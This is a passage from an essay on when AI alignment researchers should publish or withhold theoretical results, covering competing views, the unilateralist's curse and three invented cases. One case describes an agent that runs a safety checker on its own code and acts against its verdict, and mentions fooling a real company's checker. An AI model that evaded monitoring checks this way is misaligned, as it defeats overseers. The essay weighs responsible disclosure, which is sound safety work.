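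The author then chooses an audience. Hobbhahn and Chan list the options from narrowest to widest: a document shared with a few trusted people, a post on an alignment forum, a public preprint, and a conference paper. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar problems, which a forum post can usually reach. A conference paper adds prestige and recruits, but also reaches many readers who care mainly about capabilities. Choosing a narrower option doesn't reliably limit the audience, because a popular thread on social media can bring a forum post to thousands of people.

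They recommend caution by default, since nobody can unpublish a result. They also warn against learning too much from experience. A few results account for most of the good and harm that research does, so publishing five minor findings without trouble teaches a researcher almost nothing about the risk of a major one. An author who is unsure should ask someone more senior. Newcomers working alone on a first project shouldn't worry much, because they are very unlikely to find anything dangerous.

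The criteria conflict for alignment theory. A theory of agency is more foundational than a probe, which counts against publishing it, but it is also much further from any system an engineer could change. The long delay between Euler's theorem and its use in RSA suggests that this distance should count for more when deciding whether to publish theory.

#### Other researchers' answers

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several colleagues for their views. Richard Ngo would publish almost all interpretability research and thought the field had much bigger things to worry about. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought choosing a project mattered more than deciding whether to publish. He thought that if publishing a result would do harm, its author should probably have worked on something else. He would still ask whether a paper directly helps capabilities researchers without improving anyone's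 understanding of models. He thought it hopeless to track indirect effects, such as someone later building on a basic insight.

Stephen Casper likewise thought that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing, and he wanted anyone who does it to have no stake in the profits. Lucius Bushnaq was more worried. He suspected that detecting deception reliably would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Anyone who understood that much could probably build far better models. He wanted research groups to set up confidentiality agreements early, before they had anything to keep secret.

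Nanda's and Casper's advice assumes that a researcher can see the danger in advance. Soares doubts that this is possible for theory, hence his general caution. One comment on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued instead that researchers have good reason to hold back when they suspect a specific danger, like the physicists who saw that fission might produce a bomb, but not when they only have a general feeling that understanding might be dangerous. That seems the better rule for most theory, though someone still has to look for specific dangers before concluding that there are none.

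### Calls for more secrecy

Soares returned to the subject in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He still supported interpretability research and guessed that the field wasn't close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected it to reach such insights before it understood enough to make AI safe, and he wanted researchers to keep their work private at that point. He preferred a network across organizations whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance the capabilities frontier. He thought it much more important for people doing open capabilities research to stop publishing. He left the trade-off to the interpretability researchers.

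The proposal is hard to apply because researchers would have to stop publishing before anyone could prove that the time to stop had come. A field that has always published also has no private network for sharing its work, which is a reason to build one early, as Bushnaq suggested.

Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, would keep nearly all ideas about AI private, however important they seem. Leake argues that aligned AI is harder to build than unaligned AI, that an alignment design is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, and that the people trying to build any powerful AI outnumber those who care about alignment and have much more money. On this view, a published idea will usually help that larger group more. Leake adds that people who care about alignment may already have more of the ideas they need, so they gain less from a new one.

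That last step is the weakest, because if Soares is right that researchers are still confused about what "optimization" means, alignment researchers are missing a great deal. But Leake's other arguments don't depend on that step. Leake also rejects the excuse that any single paper has a tiny effect, because a tiny effect can still be harmful. Leake thinks hardly any paper meets the ratio model's standard.

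Several people objected that this overestimates how much an idea alone helps engineers, which is in line with the "nobody cares" model. Researchers who are afraid to discuss capabilities may also think less clearly about alignment. Someone who never exposes an insight to criticism can keep believing it is revolutionary, and so hide it even more carefully.

Leake wants trusted researchers to share ideas privately but acknowledges that no infrastructure exists for this, and for now advises people to keep their ideas to themselves. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that anyone who receives an idea in confidence should keep it secret if the person who told them considers it an "exfohazard" (information that does harm by spreading to other people), even if they disagree. People who follow this norm are fairly safe to talk to, but they might drift towards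 a related topic, work out the idea again, and sincerely believe that they had found it on their own.

### The case for openness

Open publication helps newcomers find alignment research and helps research groups find newcomers. Private sharing can't fully replace this, because a private network can only invite people its members already know, and the person best able to finish a theory may be a student in another field. MIRI, which had long needed an unusual kind of mathematician, put recruitment first among the drawbacks of its nondisclosure policy.

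Publication also catches mistakes. Hobbhahn and Chan note that authors take more care when they expect strangers to read their work, and strangers find faults that colleagues miss. A small group whose members all learned the subject from one another is especially likely to miss a flaw in a definition.

The theorist who replied to Wentworth pointed out that a safety method also has to reach the people building the systems. Soares accepts that useful findings must be published eventually. He also accepts that waiting gives others less time to build on them and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering them.

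How much harm secrecy does to research depends on the stage of the work. Theories often begin with one or two people, and Soares thinks that small groups produce most conceptual breakthroughs, so a few months of privacy early on does little damage. Privacy does much more damage once a theory is ready for many people to work on. Interpretability, for example, has advanced through many small contributions, and people who imagine it as a single insight tend to underestimate how much secrecy would harm it.

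### What the large AI companies do

Leading AI companies say less about their publication decisions than MIRI or Conjecture do. Anthropic has said it considers no research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI, and has a formal review for difficult cases. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to get papers approved and was holding some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Much of the reported concern was that publishing would help competitors.

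In 2026 Anthropic released its study of automated alignment research and OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts, while Google withheld its quantum circuits. OpenAI released so many manuscripts at once that probably no one had carefully considered what each might contribute to AI.

These companies don't publish the designs of their newest models, so they would probably also keep private a theory that made training cheaper, whatever their staff thought about safety. Theorists elsewhere therefore can't tell whether a result they are withholding is already in use at these companies.

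### The unilateralist's curse

A theorist who decides alone has another problem, which is that other people may have the same idea. Suppose five researchers independently find a result that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each is careful, with only a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and each publishes if it seems safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

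One researcher deciding alone would have released the result 10% of the time. When any of five researchers can release it, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about the effects of publishing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

If the five could find each other and take a majority vote, release would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, so its chance would fall below 1%. If they can't, each should demand stronger evidence before publishing. To bring the group's risk back down to 10%, each would have to cut their own chance of error to about 2%.

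The calculation assumes that people err independently. If all five rely on the same false belief about how companies train models, they will all be wrong, and a vote won't help. Consulting one person with a different background is therefore better than consulting four colleagues from the same office.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose a result is beneficial, and each of five people has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to it. Under a rule like Conjecture's, which lets any member block publication, there is a 41% chance that the result stays private. Whether this is better than the original curse depends on whether publishing a harmful result is worse than withholding a good one. Only the withholding can be reversed, because the team can still publish later.

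The curse matters less as more people learn of an idea. If four others know a harmful result and each has a 10% chance of releasing it, a fifth person's silence keeps it secret about 66% of the time. If forty others know, that falls to about 1.5%. Once the idea is in print, all that matters is how much extra attention another mention would bring. Leake warns that an idea can be public and still obscure, so even moving it from 85% to 87% known does some harm. That is true of a striking idea that people have overlooked, but for most theory, the "nobody cares" model suggests that one more mention won't be noticed.

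If only one person discovers a theorem for years, the unilateralist's curse hardly applies. The main danger is that this person will misjudge whether to publish, so a second opinion is still worth having.

### Three invented results

These sources disagree about what to do by default but mostly raise the same considerations. An author should look for a specific route from the result to an attack or a more capable system, decide who must read the result for it to improve safety, and estimate how soon others will have it anyway. Publication is permanent, so an author with serious doubts has reason to begin with a small audience. Three hypothetical results show how this might work.

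#### A limit on verifying agents

Suppose a theorist proves that no program can check every AI agent for a certain kind of bad behaviour. Let $V$ be a checker that reads an agent's code and labels it safe or unsafe. The theorist constructs an agent $D$ that runs $V$ on its own code and then does the opposite of what the label predicts:

$$D \text{ breaks the rule} \iff V(D) = \text{safe}$$

If $V$ labels $D$ safe, $D$ breaks the rule. If $V$ labels it unsafe, $D$ behaves perfectly. Either way, the checker is wrong.

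The theorist should ask whether the proof gives anyone a way past a checker that people actually use. This one doesn't, because $D$ is an artificial program built for the proof, and Alan Turing used much the same trick in 1936. The theorem also makes no system more capable. Companies and regulators who might otherwise trust a universal checker ought to read it, and they won't see it in a private document. A specialist in verification should review the assumptions, mainly to make sure the paper doesn't overstate the result, and then the theorist should publish it openly. Even MIRI's policy would allow this, since the theorem has a specific safety benefit.

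If the theorist has also built an agent that fools a particular company's checker, they should tell the company privately and give it time to replace the checker, perhaps the 90 days that security researchers often allow. They can publish the general theorem immediately, but without hinting that a working example exists. Google's announcement about its circuits showed how quickly such a hint can attract people.

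#### A proof that suggests faster training

A second theorist wants to know when further training changes a model's goals. The theorist proves a limit on how fast the weights can move without disrupting what the model has already learned. The proof suggests a new rule for setting the learning rate, using a number that training software already calculates. In theory, the rule would cut training steps by 30%.

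Here the route to greater capability is obvious. On a training run that costs $100 million, the rule might save about $30 million, and an engineer could try it in an afternoon. Only a few researchers who study how goals change need the theorem for safety, and the theorist can send it to them directly. Conjecture would classify the project as secret, and Hobbhahn and Chan would first share it with a small circle.

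The theorist should consult someone who trains large models, has no financial interest in faster training, and has agreed to keep the idea confidential even if they think the worry is excessive. The two can then test the rule privately on small networks. It will probably fail, as many rules that look good in theory do. If it fails, they can publish the whole proof.

If the rule works, the researchers should share it with only a few people and not publish it. They might still want to publish the part about goals. To check whether that is safe, they could ask an expert who hasn't seen the rule what the shortened paper suggests about training. They should also try this with an AI system, which might work out the missing rule faster than a person. It should be an open-weight model on their own computer, because uploading the paper to a company's chatbot would send the idea to the kind of organization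 they are trying to keep it from.

They should also set a date to reconsider, perhaps in six months. Many people work on training methods, so others may well find the same rule, and some companies may already use it. If the rule appears elsewhere, withholding it no longer helps, and they can publish the full paper. Until then, the delay avoids a mistake that can't be undone and barely hinders the safety researchers, who already have the theorem.

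#### A definition of abstraction

A third theorist proposes a definition of a good high-level concept. Let $X$ be the full details of some object, $Y$ be everything far away from it, and $S$ be a summary of $X$. The summary counts as an abstraction if it is as small as possible and satisfies

$$I(X; Y \mid S) = 0$$

Once a person knows the summary $S$, the remaining details of $X$ provide no more information about $Y$. For a tank of gas, $S$ might be the temperature, volume and amount of gas, because the position of each molecule makes no difference to someone across the room. A person can use the definition to recognize such a summary, but it includes no method for finding one.

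The theorist should ask a colleague who studies how networks represent information whether they could turn the definition into a training objective. The colleague would probably mention the information bottleneck, a 1999 method that compresses data while keeping what helps predict another variable, so the nearest practical idea has been public for decades. If the colleague can't see what the new definition would add for an engineer, nobody has a specific suspicion to act on.

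The theorist should publish the definition, starting with an alignment forum. It will be useful for safety only if it matches the concepts that real networks learn, and testing that takes people with different skills. Readers may also find a case in which the equation holds but the summary is plainly not a concept anyone would use. A small circle of friends could easily miss such a case.

Leake would keep the definition private, and under MIRI's 2018 policy it would also stay private unless someone could name a benefit from releasing it. A reasonable argument for privacy is that the definition, like probability theory, might be harmless by itself but eventually become central to more powerful AI. But that argument would apply equally to any good definition of abstraction, and waiting a year would do little to resolve the uncertainty. Whoever discovers a fast algorithm for finding $S$, however,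 should treat it like the training rule and test it privately first, even though the definition is already public.
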